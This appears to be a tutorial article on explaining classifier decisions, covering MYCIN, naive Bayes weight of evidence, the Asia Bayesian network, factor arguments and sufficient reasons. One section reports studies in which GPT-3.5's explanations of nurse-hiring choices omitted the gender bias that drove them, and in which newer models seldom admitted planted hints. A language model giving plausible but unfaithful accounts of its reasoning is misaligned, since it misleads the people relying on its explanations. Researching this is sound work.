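# Explaining individual classifier decisions: attribution, surrogate models and Bayesian networks

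## Classifiers, decisions and the questions an explanation can answer

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applications to grant, and e-mail providers use them to separate spam from ordinary mail. Each item in the description, such as an applicant's income or a word in a message, is called a feature. Most classifiers compute a score from the features, often the probability that the case belongs to the class of interest, and then compare the score with a cut-off chosen beforehand, called the threshold. A score that reaches the threshold produces one decision, and a lower score produces the other.

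People affected by a classifier's decision usually see only the outcome. They may ask for an explanation, and so may the engineers who maintain the classifier or the officials who answer for its use. There is little agreement on what they should get. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, complain that researchers in the field have no agreed definition of an explanation. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) reports that the term is used loosely to mean some information about what influences the decision of a model (here, the classifier). Many different explanations fit that definition, and several can be true of the same decision.

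### MYCIN's two commands

Building explanations into programs goes back to MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN used if–then rules that its builders had collected from medical experts. The project team's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces the explanations to a debugging command, RULE, which displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing the same rule in English would tell a physician why the program was asking a question. Randy Davis, a member of the project, then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

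*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, MYCIN prints three facts it has already established about the organism, and then the rule that needs the answer. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again shows the goal that this finding would serve. To see the grounds for a conclusion, the user types HOW. When the user asks how MYCIN established the organism's response to oxygen, the program names a rule; when the user asks the same about a stain test, it reports that the user supplied the result at question 11. A refused borrower who asks "why?" wants something closer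 to HOW, because the borrower is asking about a conclusion and MYCIN's WHY explained the program's questions.

The case for all this rested partly on a survey, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, in which Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a computer adviser from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain diagnoses and treatment decisions highest, at 1.42, and the demand that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject even an accurate system if it gave advice dogmatically.

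Later writers stated this more strongly. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, describe the survey as an experiment showing that physicians are "very reluctant" to accept a machine's advice when they cannot understand how the machine obtained it. But the researchers did not observe any physician accepting or refusing advice. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, of whom 41% replied. The survey is decent evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done without them.

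MYCIN could answer HOW by printing rules because it reasoned with rules. Many later systems, including Bayesian networks, compute with probabilities instead. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the nodes that point to it. Lacave and Díez argue that such systems need explanations more than MYCIN did because their calculations follow probability theory rather than imitate how a person reasons.

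### A small admissions classifier

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) illustrates its methods on a classifier small enough to work through by hand. The classifier uses four yes/no features to decide whether a university admits an applicant: whether the applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and has the expected grades (G). It is a naive Bayes classifier, a Bayesian network in which each feature's only parent is the class, so the model treats the features as independent of one another within each class.

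Each feature has a false positive rate, the share of the "reject" class that has the feature, and a false negative rate, the share of the "admit" class that lacks it.

| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| W, work experience | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| F, first-time applicant | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| E, passed entrance exam | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| G, expected grades | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The exam is a poor test in this invented university, since 60% of the people in the "admit" class fail it. The last two numbers in the classifier are the prior probability of admission, which is 0.30 before any fact about the applicant is known, and the threshold, which is 0.50.

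Take an applicant with work experience who is applying for the first time, but who failed the exam and lacks the grades. The classifier gives this person a probability of admission of 0.2552 and therefore a rejection. The calculation is easiest to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at p = 0.50, positive above and negative below, so with this threshold an applicant gets in when the total is zero or more. Bayes' theorem, combined with the independence assumption, makes the log-odds of admission a plain sum:

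log-odds of admission = ln(0.30/0.70) + the sum, over the four facts, of ln(share of the "admit" class with that fact / share of the "reject" class with that fact)

A "yes" on a feature therefore contributes ln((1 − false negative rate)/false positive rate), and a "no" contributes ln(false negative rate/(1 − false positive rate)). For this applicant:

| Term | Calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
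| Prior | ln(0.30/0.70) | −0.85 |
| W: yes | ln(0.96/0.10) | +2.26 |
| F: yes | ln(0.70/0.20) | +1.25 |
| E: no | ln(0.60/0.85) | −0.35 |
| G: no | ln(0.03/0.89) | −3.39 |
| Total | | −1.07 |

(The rounded terms add up to −1.08; the total of −1.07 comes from the unrounded ones.) Raising e to the power −1.07 gives odds of about 0.343, and dividing those odds by 1.343 gives the probability of 0.2552 that Shih and colleagues report. Each feature's term is the weight of evidence of its observed value, which is how much that value changes the log-odds.

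Four yes/no features allow only sixteen kinds of applicant, so the whole classifier fits in a table.

| W | F | E | G | Probability of admission | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 0.0002 | reject |
| no | no | no | yes | 0.0426 | reject |
| no | no | yes | no | 0.0006 | reject |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.1438 | reject |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.0016 | reject |
| no | yes | no | yes | 0.2933 | reject |
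| no | yes | yes | no | 0.0060 | reject |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.6105 | admit |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.0354 | reject |
| yes | no | no | yes | 0.9057 | admit |
| yes | no | yes | no | 0.1218 | reject |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.9732 | admit |
| yes | yes | no | no | 0.2552 | reject |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.9890 | admit |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 0.5642 | admit |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.9971 | admit |

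Shih and colleagues call the mapping from features to the last column the classifier's decision function. Any classifier that makes yes/no decisions has one, however it is implemented. The decision function drops the scores, so applicants at 0.5642 and 0.9971 receive the same decision. It also depends on the choice of threshold, which has nothing to do with the applicants. Raising the threshold to 0.90 turns two of the six admitted profiles into rejections without changing any probabilities. Explaining how a score arose is therefore different from explaining why the decision fell on one side of the threshold, and some explanation methods do only one of these.

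### One decision or the whole model

The sixteen-row table is what the literature calls a global explanation, because it covers the classifier's behaviour for every applicant. The five-term sum covers only one applicant, so it is a local explanation. Lacave and Díez make much the same distinction for Bayesian networks, between explaining the model, meaning the knowledge stored in it, and explaining the reasoning that led to a result in a particular case.

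Neither kind of explanation replaces the other. In this classifier, a "yes" on any feature raises the probability of admission (Shih and colleagues call such a classifier monotone). That is useful to know about the classifier as a whole, but it doesn't tell an applicant with work experience why the university turned them down. A local explanation, such as the sum above, holds for anyone with the same four answers, but an applicant with different answers needs a different sum. A table of every combination of answers to thirty yes/no features would need more than a billion rows, which is one reason so much of the research concentrates on single decisions.

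Explanations also differ in where they come from. A person can read the admissions classifier directly, because its log-odds are a sum with one visible term per feature, and the explanation is that calculation written out. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, count Bayesian networks among the inherently interpretable models, alongside linear models and decision trees. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of learned weights and cannot be read this way, so researchers use a separate procedure to compute an explanation afterwards, which they call post hoc. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that a post hoc explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

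The label "interpretable" still deserves some suspicion. Even a linear model becomes hard to read when its features depend on one another, or when they are single pixels that mean nothing on their own. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) goes further and treats inherent interpretability as a claim that needs checking. Its example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers had taken those weights as an explanation of the output, until several studies gave reasons to doubt that they reflected what the model was doing.

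### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg's worry depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, and had it explain each answer. A language model that must pick from a fixed set of answers is acting as a classifier. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Across 100 trials, GPT-3.5 picked the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations referred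 to traits and skills in 85% of cases and to age in 62%. Matton and colleagues then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. Candidate A, now a woman, won 70% of the time, although candidate B should have stayed ahead if skills and age had decided the matter. None of the explanations for either version of the question mentioned gender.

A hiring manager who saw only one of those explanations would have had no reason to object. In one sample from the original version, GPT-3.5's explanation was that only candidate B had problem-solving skills. In one from the swapped version, it was that candidate A had more life and work experience.

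Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, say an explanation can be unfaithful in two ways. An explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, as with gender here, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. They also found incompleteness in newer models by planting a hint at one of the answers in multiple-choice questions. When the hint had changed the model's answer, explanations from Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged it about 23% of the time and those from Gemma-4-12B 12%, after a correction for chance.

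The admissions classifier shows the opposite mismatch. The five-term sum is faithful because it is the calculation, but an admissions officer might well find it odd that failing the entrance exam lowers an applicant's total by only 0.35, while missing the expected grades lowers it by 3.39. This oddity is in the model, so an explanation that hid it would be less accurate, even if it seemed more plausible.

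This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of the assessment of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human approval measures plausibility. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also doubt that complete faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. How to measure the degree remains open. The process inside a model is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

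### Five questions about one applicant

Suppose the rejected applicant, with work experience and a first application but no exam pass and no grades, asks the university "why?" The question could mean at least five things:

- Which facts counted for me and which against me, and how heavily?
- Which facts settled the matter, whatever the others had been?
- How does my score compare with somebody else's, and which features account for the gap?
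- What simpler rule imitates the classifier, at least for applicants like me?
- What change would have reversed the decision?

These questions have different kinds of answers. A question about what counted for and against the applicant needs a signed number for each fact. The facts that settled the decision form a set without numbers, called a sufficient reason when the set is minimal. A comparison depends on the other applicant, so the same features can receive different shares when a different applicant is used for comparison. The simpler rule is a second classifier, which may disagree with the first. The change that would reverse the decision describes a hypothetical applicant.

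Scott and colleagues, who built MYCIN, list nine kinds of explanation that a consultation program should be able to give, including why it failed to make a certain decision and why it did not use a piece of information. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller compiled a bank of questions that users might ask an AI system and used it in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) then matched such questions to methods. For instance, a list of important features answers "Why?", while a counterfactual explanation answers "How to be that?" by describing a changed version of the case that would have received a different decision.

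Bordt and colleagues think the question should always come before the method. They treat the output of an explanation algorithm as a statistic, a summary of a complicated function in a few numbers, which has an interpretation only if it captures some intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. In their view, counterfactual explanations meet this standard because they answer the question of what would need to change, and so do anchors, which mark out a region of similar cases that should receive the same label. They are more critical of attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in one output. Attribution methods are all meant to show which features are important to a prediction, but they often give very different numbers for the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues infer that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance.

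## Evidence and its weight in a Bayesian network

The admissions classifier's log-odds are a sum with one term per fact, so an applicant can see which facts counted and how heavily. The sum works only because the model treats the features as independent within each class. Real evidence is often connected. For example, two symptoms can come from one disease, and two documents can repeat the same mistake. A Bayesian network can represent such connections, but the weight of a fact then depends on what else is known.

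### The Asia network

Darwiche (2010), in *Bayesian networks*, describes a Bayesian network as a compact representation of a probability distribution that is usually too large to write out. The graph and the tables give every complete combination of values a probability, which is a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product, over all variables i, of P(xᵢ | the values of i's parents)

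The Asia network, which Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988, is a common teaching example. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) introduces it through a patient who sees a doctor about shortness of breath and fears lung cancer. Bronchitis or tuberculosis could also be the cause. Smoking makes cancer and bronchitis more likely, and a recent trip to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely. Tuberculosis and cancer tend to produce an abnormal X-ray.

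| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | none | 0.01 |
| Smoking | none | 0.50 |
| Tuberculosis | visit to Asia | 0.05 after a visit, 0.01 otherwise |
| Lung cancer | smoking | 0.10 for smokers, 0.01 for others |
| Bronchitis | smoking | 0.60 for smokers, 0.30 for others |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | tuberculosis, lung cancer | 1 if the patient has either, 0 otherwise |
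| Abnormal X-ray | tuberculosis or cancer | 0.98 if yes, 0.05 if no |
| Breathlessness | tuberculosis or cancer, bronchitis | 0.90 with both, 0.80 with bronchitis only, 0.70 with the other only, 0.10 with neither |

Eight yes/no variables have 256 combinations of values, and the 18 numbers in these tables determine the probability of each combination. All the percentages below for this network follow from those numbers.

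A Bayesian network is compact because it omits arrows between some variables. Given the values of its parents, each variable is independent of its non-descendants. Darwiche points out that exactly one probability distribution satisfies both these independence assumptions and the network's conditional probability tables.

Neither bronchitis nor lung cancer causes the other in this network, but a diagnosis of bronchitis raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 7.0% because it makes smoking, their common cause, more likely. If the doctor already knows that the patient smokes, the probability of lung cancer is 10% with or without bronchitis, because knowing a common cause blocks the path between its effects.

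Tuberculosis and lung cancer, by contrast, are independent until the doctor learns something about an effect they share. An abnormal X-ray raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 48.9%, and that of tuberculosis from 1.0% to 9.2%. If a further test then confirms tuberculosis, the probability of cancer drops back to 5.5%, because tuberculosis by itself accounts for the X-ray. Researchers call this explaining away. In Darwiche's example, either a fire or tampering can trigger an alarm. Once the alarm has gone off, seeing smoke makes tampering less likely, although smoke and tampering are not directly connected.

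### Good's weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good gave an exact form to the question of how much a fact counts, developing an idea that Charles Sanders Peirce had published in 1878. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use his definition as the basis for a method of explaining classifiers. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, the weight of evidence is

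woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis h by some factor, and the weight of the evidence is the natural log of that factor. Suppose a fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among those without it. A fever then doubles the odds of flu, so its weight is ln 2, or about 0.69. The weight is the same whether flu is rare or common that month, because the base rate is already included in the starting log-odds.

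Alvarez-Melis and his co-authors count this separation as an advantage, since people tend to neglect base rates when they interpret a probability. An earlier paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), gives an example from a naive Bayes classifier for breast tumours. The classifier called one sample malignant even though the starting log-odds and the cells' radius and area counted slightly against that. The cells' concavity and compactness counted strongly in favour and outweighed these, which the final probability alone would not show.

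For more than one piece of evidence, weights obey a chain rule:

woe(h : e₁ and e₂) = woe(h : e₁) + woe(h : e₂ | e₁)

The last term is log [ P(e₂ | e₁, h) / P(e₂ | e₁, not h) ], the weight of e₂ once e₁ is known. Each further fact adds a term conditional on all the facts before it. In a naive Bayes classifier, conditioning on earlier facts makes no difference, so the chain rule becomes the plain sum from the admissions example.

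### One grade record, entered twice

Suppose the university's database holds two copies of each applicant's grade record, and the admissions classifier receives both as separate features. One applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time and has passed the exam, but lacks the expected grades. With one grade record, the classifier puts the probability of admission at 0.5642 and admits the applicant. The missing grades contribute −3.39 to the log-odds. With both records, a naive Bayes classifier treats the copy as new evidence and adds another −3.39, which lowers the probability to 0.0418, so it rejects the applicant.

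A network with an arrow from the original record to the copy avoids the mistake. If the original shows no grades, neither does the copy, whether the class is "admit" or "reject". The copy's weight given the original is therefore ln(1/1) = 0, so the probability stays at 0.5642.

If an explanation of the naive Bayes decision listed −3.39 twice, it would be faithful, since both terms are in the calculation. The model wrongly assumes that the two records are independent, and only a reader who knew they were the same would notice the error.

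### Why the order of telling matters

The chain rule determines the total weight of the evidence but not how to divide it. Whichever the network receives first, the original grade record or its copy, has a weight of −3.39, and the other has none.

The same thing happens with evidence that no one would call a duplicate. Suppose the chest patient's X-ray is abnormal and a test rules out tuberculosis. The weights of the two findings for lung cancer are:

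| Finding | Weight if the X-ray comes first | Weight if the tuberculosis test comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray | +2.80 | +2.98 |
| No tuberculosis | +0.18 | 0 |
| Total | +2.98 | +2.98 |

Both orders give a 53.3% probability of cancer. On its own, the absence of tuberculosis does not change the probability of cancer, because the two diseases are independent. Once the X-ray is known to be abnormal, the absence of tuberculosis raises that probability because it removes another explanation for the abnormality.

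The weight of a negative tuberculosis test depends on which findings the user has already entered, so it has no single value, even for someone who knows every number in the network. Lacave and Díez note this dependence in the evidence balance sheet of Madigan and colleagues, a display that lists each finding with its weight for the hypothesis. The weights in the method of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also depend on order, because the method calculates the weight of each group of features conditional on the groups before it. In a clinic, a natural choice is the order in which results arrive. The entries on an application form arrive together and have no natural order, so one option is to average the weights over all orders, as Shapley values do.

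### Four things to explain

Lacave and Díez distinguish between explaining the evidence, the model and the reasoning, so someone who asks for an explanation of a Bayesian network may not be asking about the weight of evidence.

Elvira, a program from several Spanish universities, explains the model by colouring each arrow according to whether higher values of the parent make higher values of the child more likely. For the chest network, it could show, without reference to any particular patient, that smoking makes bronchitis more likely.

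An explanation of the network's reasoning can justify the result it produced, show why a result the user expected did not appear, or show what the result would have been with different findings. The table of weights above justifies the network's result for lung cancer.

Explanation of the evidence looks for values of the unobserved variables that would account for the findings, as a doctor looks for the disease behind a set of symptoms. It uses the model to explain the patient's condition, so it doesn't explain why a classifier produced its output.

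Derks and de Waal add explanation of decisions, which addresses whether the user knows enough to decide and, if not, what further information to collect. One tool is sensitivity analysis, which changes the probabilities in the network's tables to see which affect the output. Another is the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision would stand if further facts became known.

### Following the evidence through the network

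In the admissions classifier, every feature is one arrow away from the class. In the Asia network, an X-ray result reaches lung cancer only through the variable "tuberculosis or cancer". Bronchitis can affect the probability of breathlessness by two routes, directly along the arrow between them and indirectly back to smoking, forward to lung cancer, and from there to breathlessness. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, notes that a general attribution method such as SHAP can show that bronchitis matters but doesn't directly show which route matters more.

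Druzdzel and Henrion proposed an early method that used no numbers. As Lacave and Díez describe it, the method marks each arrow as positive or negative and passes the signs along the paths. It then turns each step into a sentence, such as "B is evidence for A" when the reasoning goes from an effect to its cause. But when a positive path and a negative path meet, the combined sign is often unknown.

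INSITE, which Suermondt developed at Stanford University in the early 1990s, uses the probabilities. By Lacave and Díez's account it looks first for the findings that influenced the hypothesis. It leaves out a finding, or a set of findings, and measures the cost of the omission with cross-entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

H(P; Q) = the sum, over the possible values d of the hypothesis, of P(d) × log [ P(d) / Q(d) ]

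For the chest patient, let P be the probabilities given both findings and Q the probabilities without one of them. Leaving out the X-ray lowers the probability of lung cancer from 53.3% to 5.5%, which gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) of 0.88. Leaving out the tuberculosis test lowers it only to 48.9%, and the divergence is about 0.004.

INSITE then searches for the paths through which the influential findings affect the hypothesis and calculates the strength of each path. Its display highlights the paths that agree with the overall result and shades those that conflict with it. The computation grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows.

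Leaving out one finding at a time avoids the problem of order, but it can miss the influence of redundant findings. If a network contains two linked copies of a grade record, leaving out either copy does not change the result, so each looks irrelevant even though the grades may have determined it. INSITE can also leave out sets of findings, which matters here because leaving out both copies together reveals their influence.

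Support graphs borrow from the theory of argumentation. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a two-phase method by Timmer and colleagues. The first phase builds a graph of the ways other variables could support a conclusion about the variable of interest, before anyone has entered a finding. The second uses the actual findings to build arguments along the edges of this graph. An argument for the chest patient might go from the abnormal X-ray to "tuberculosis or cancer", and from there, together with the absence of tuberculosis, to lung cancer. Sevilla objects that such a step does not separate the effects of its premises. A reader would see that the absence of tuberculosis contributed, but not how much.

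### Factor arguments

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, try to supply the missing strengths. A factor is a table that gives a positive number to each value of a variable or combination of variables. The probability tables of the network are factors, and so are observations: "tuberculosis is absent" has a 1 for absent and a 0 for present. A factor argument is a route, possibly with several branches, that starts from observations and passes through the network's tables to the target variable. At each table the method computes a step effect:

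step effect on Y = (sum of table × premises) / (sum of table)

Both sums run over all the variables in the table except Y. The division is meant to remove what the table would contribute without evidence.

The example that Sevilla and colleagues use is the patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis:

1. The X-ray is abnormal in 98% of patients who have tuberculosis or cancer and in 5% of the rest. Rescaled to add up to 1, these numbers give "tuberculosis or cancer" an update of 0.9515 for yes and 0.0485 for no.
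2. Tuberculosis is absent, so "tuberculosis or cancer" can be true only if the patient has cancer. The update passes unchanged to lung cancer, with 0.9515 for yes and 0.0485 for no.
3. The strength of the argument is the log of the ratio, ln(0.9515/0.0485) = 2.98.

The program then writes the argument in words. It reports the two observations, then states that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer strongly more likely. The adverb is "strongly" if the log-odds change by more than 1, "moderately" if by more than 0.5 and "weakly" if by more than 0.1.

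These adverbs may mislead. Lacave and Díez describe an experiment by Elsaesser and Henrion in which people's choice of words for a change in probability depended more on the difference between the two probabilities than on their ratio or the ratio of their odds. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% increases the log-odds by 1.1, so the program would label the outcome "strongly" more likely, though few patients would describe it that way.

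The method also needs a rule for which routes to combine into one argument. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with two fair coins, A and B, and a variable C that is true only when both land heads. Heads on either coin alone multiplies the odds of C by 3. When both land heads, C is certain, but presenting the two facts separately would suggest that the odds are multiplied by 9, from 1:3 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The program therefore compares the effect of a combined argument with the product of the effects of its parts, and presents the parts separately only when the two are close. It lists the resulting arguments from strongest to weakest and usually shows only the first few.

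For the chest patient, the strength of 2.98 equals the exact weight of evidence in the table of orders above, but the two do not always agree. Sevilla and colleagues call the step effect "purely heuristic" and acknowledge that it has no clear semantics. If the X-ray is abnormal and nobody has tested for tuberculosis, Sevilla's 2021 formula gives a strength of only 0.64 for lung cancer, while the exact weight is 2.80. The formula sums over the two states of tuberculosis as if they were equally likely, although only about 1% of patients have the disease. The program would therefore label strong evidence as moderate.

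Sevilla and colleagues tested how much such errors matter on seven networks of 5 to 37 nodes. On 200 random queries for each, they compared the probabilities implied by the arguments with those from message passing, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in a network. The average error was between 0.07 and 0.14, which they call "somewhat large", but the rank correlation was at least 0.92 in every network. The arguments seem reliable enough for telling strong evidence from weak, but they are less suitable for explaining a close decision, because an error of 0.14 could easily move a case across a threshold. Computing time also limits the method to networks of around 20 nodes. In a small user study, readers preferred the method's texts to two alternatives.

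### Intermediate variables in a classifier

*Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of showing intermediate steps to classifiers. One of its examples is a classifier that decides whether to play outside. It first predicts rain from temperature and air pressure, then decides based on wind, temperature and the predicted rain. When the wind is low, the temperature medium and the pressure low, it predicts rain and decides against playing.

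An influence-driven explanation is a graph of the links that led to this result, each with a label. In one version, the labels are "support" and "attack". Low pressure supports the prediction of rain, and medium temperature attacks it. The predicted rain supports the decision to stay in, while the wind and the temperature attack it. Another version keeps only the links that matter for changing the outcome, which here are those from pressure to rain and from rain to the decision. This matches the classifier's full table of decisions, where high pressure with the same wind and temperature leads to a prediction of no rain and a decision to play.

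An explanation restricted to inputs and outputs would link pressure directly to the decision and omit rain. Rago and colleagues object that such explanations can be identical for two systems that work in completely different ways. But their own definition ignores dependencies between observations, so the explanation would omit the arrow from a grade record to its copy.

### Language models and network structure

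Sevilla and colleagues generate their texts from fixed templates, and a language model could presumably write more fluent text. But recent papers have mainly used language models to build networks. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model the names and descriptions of the variables and asks it for a complete graph and its reasoning in a single query. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses language models to fill in the probability tables of networks whose graphs already exist. Combining their estimates with data gave better probabilities than the data alone.

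*ANCHOR* (2026) comes closer to explanation because it leaves a record that a person can trace. A language model supplies the factors that bear on a yes/no question, and explicit Bayesian inference combines them. According to the paper's impact statement, biases or hallucinated structures from the language model may pass into the network. A path-tracing explanation could then be faithful to the network but follow a connection that does not exist in the world.

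### The most probable and the most relevant explanation

Explaining the evidence means finding what accounts for a finding such as breathlessness. The oldest approach selects the most probable explanation, the assignment of values to all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the findings. For a breathless patient in the Asia network, this explanation is that the patient smokes, has bronchitis, has not been to Asia, has neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer, and has a normal X-ray.

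Derks and de Waal point out that the visit to Asia and the X-ray seem irrelevant to the patient's breathlessness. The method includes them because it has to give every variable a value. The complete scenario has a probability of only 46%, compared with 83% for bronchitis alone, because every added detail could be wrong. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, call such explanations overspecified. A diagnostic network may contain hundreds of diseases, but a patient almost never has more than a few of them at once.

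Leaving variables out is difficult because the method must compare explanations of different lengths. Posterior probability is unsuitable for this because adding a detail can never raise it, so the shortest explanations would always rank highest. Those explanations can be underspecified when several diseases act together. Another option is the likelihood, the probability of the findings given the explanation, but Yuan and colleagues object that irrelevant details typically leave the likelihood unchanged, so using it often fails to remove such details. Other methods prune a full explanation afterwards, but they need manually set thresholds to remove slightly relevant details.

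Yuan and colleagues use the generalised Bayes factor instead:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

Here x assigns values to one or more target variables, which the user regards as possible explanations, and e is the evidence. The logarithm of the generalised Bayes factor is Good's weight of evidence, with the evidence held fixed while the hypothesis varies. *Most Relevant Explanation* (2012) defines the most relevant explanation as the assignment with the highest generalised Bayes factor among all assignments to one or more target variables.

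Derks and de Waal report a score of 6.14 for bronchitis as an explanation of breathlessness, compared with 1.97 for lung cancer, 1.83 for tuberculosis and 1.73 for smoking. The most relevant explanation is therefore bronchitis alone.

The explanation omits smoking because it adds almost nothing once bronchitis is included. Among patients with bronchitis, 81.1% of smokers and 80.2% of non-smokers are breathless. Yuan and colleagues call the ratio of these numbers, 1.01, a conditional Bayes factor, and a value so close to 1 means that the added detail is nearly irrelevant. Adding smoking would lower the score from 6.14 to 2.95. The score would fall because the alternative to "a smoker with bronchitis" includes non-smokers with bronchitis, who are almost as likely to be breathless, so breathlessness distinguishes less well between the explanation and its alternative.

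Whether the explanation should leave out smoking depends on its purpose. Yuan and colleagues note that a doctor may want a diagnosis or the risk factors behind the symptoms. The method can provide either, but the user has to choose the target variables accordingly. If smoking and travel were the only targets, bronchitis could not appear in the explanation in place of smoking.

An explanation can have a high Bayes factor and still be improbable. An abnormal X-ray multiplies the odds of tuberculosis by 9.7, but the probability of tuberculosis is then only 9.2% because the disease is rare in this network. A doctor who uses the most relevant explanation as a diagnosis also needs to see its posterior probability.

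## Facts that are enough to settle a decision

The rejected applicant in the admissions example lacked the grades and failed the entrance exam. Together, these two facts are enough to settle the decision, because the university rejects everyone to whom both apply, whatever their other answers. Neither is enough alone, since some applicants get in without the grades and others without passing the exam. The two facts therefore matter equally to the decision, although the missing grades counted almost ten times as heavily in log-odds as the failed exam.

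### Sufficient and necessary reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision. Every possible case that shares those facts receives the same decision, and dropping any fact from the set removes that guarantee. Shih and colleagues introduced the idea as the "prime-implicant explanation", and some researchers call it an abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) adopted the name "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*.

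The rejected applicant has only one sufficient reason, the failed exam together with the missing grades. An applicant with all four features has three sufficient reasons for admission:

- WG: work experience and the expected grades
- WFE: work experience, a first application and an exam pass
- FEG: a first application, an exam pass and the expected grades

WFE is longer than WG but still belongs on the list, because an applicant who kept only two of its three facts could be rejected. Darwiche and Hirth call the whole list, joined by "or", the complete reason for the decision.

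The same applicant could also ask what changes would lose them the place. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, define a necessary reason, which for yes/no features is a minimal set of facts whose reversal changes the decision. This applicant would still be admitted after losing any one feature, so every necessary reason contains at least two facts.

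| Facts reversed | Probability of admission afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| W and F | 0.1438 | reject |
| W and E | 0.2933 | reject |
| W and G | 0.0060 | reject |
| F and G | 0.1218 | reject |
| E and G | 0.2552 | reject |
| F and E | 0.9057 | admit |

The first five pairs are the necessary reasons. The name is a little misleading, because the applicant doesn't need both facts in a pair, only at least one of them. (Darwiche and Hirth had earlier used "necessary reason" for something else, a sufficient reason that is the only one for its decision.)

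When features have more than two values, a necessary reason guarantees only that some change to its facts would reverse the decision. Darwiche and Ji describe a rejected applicant with a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The grade average and the essay together form a necessary reason. Passing the essay and raising the average to high reverses the decision, but passing the essay and lowering the average to low does not.

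Sufficient reasons also support "even if" statements. The applicant with all four features would be admitted even without good grades, because of the work experience, the first application and the exam pass. Such statements can expose a decision that depends on something it should not. In another of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a classifier admits Luna, who has passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. The rich hometown appears in all four sufficient reasons for her admission, so she would have been rejected with the same record if her hometown were not rich.

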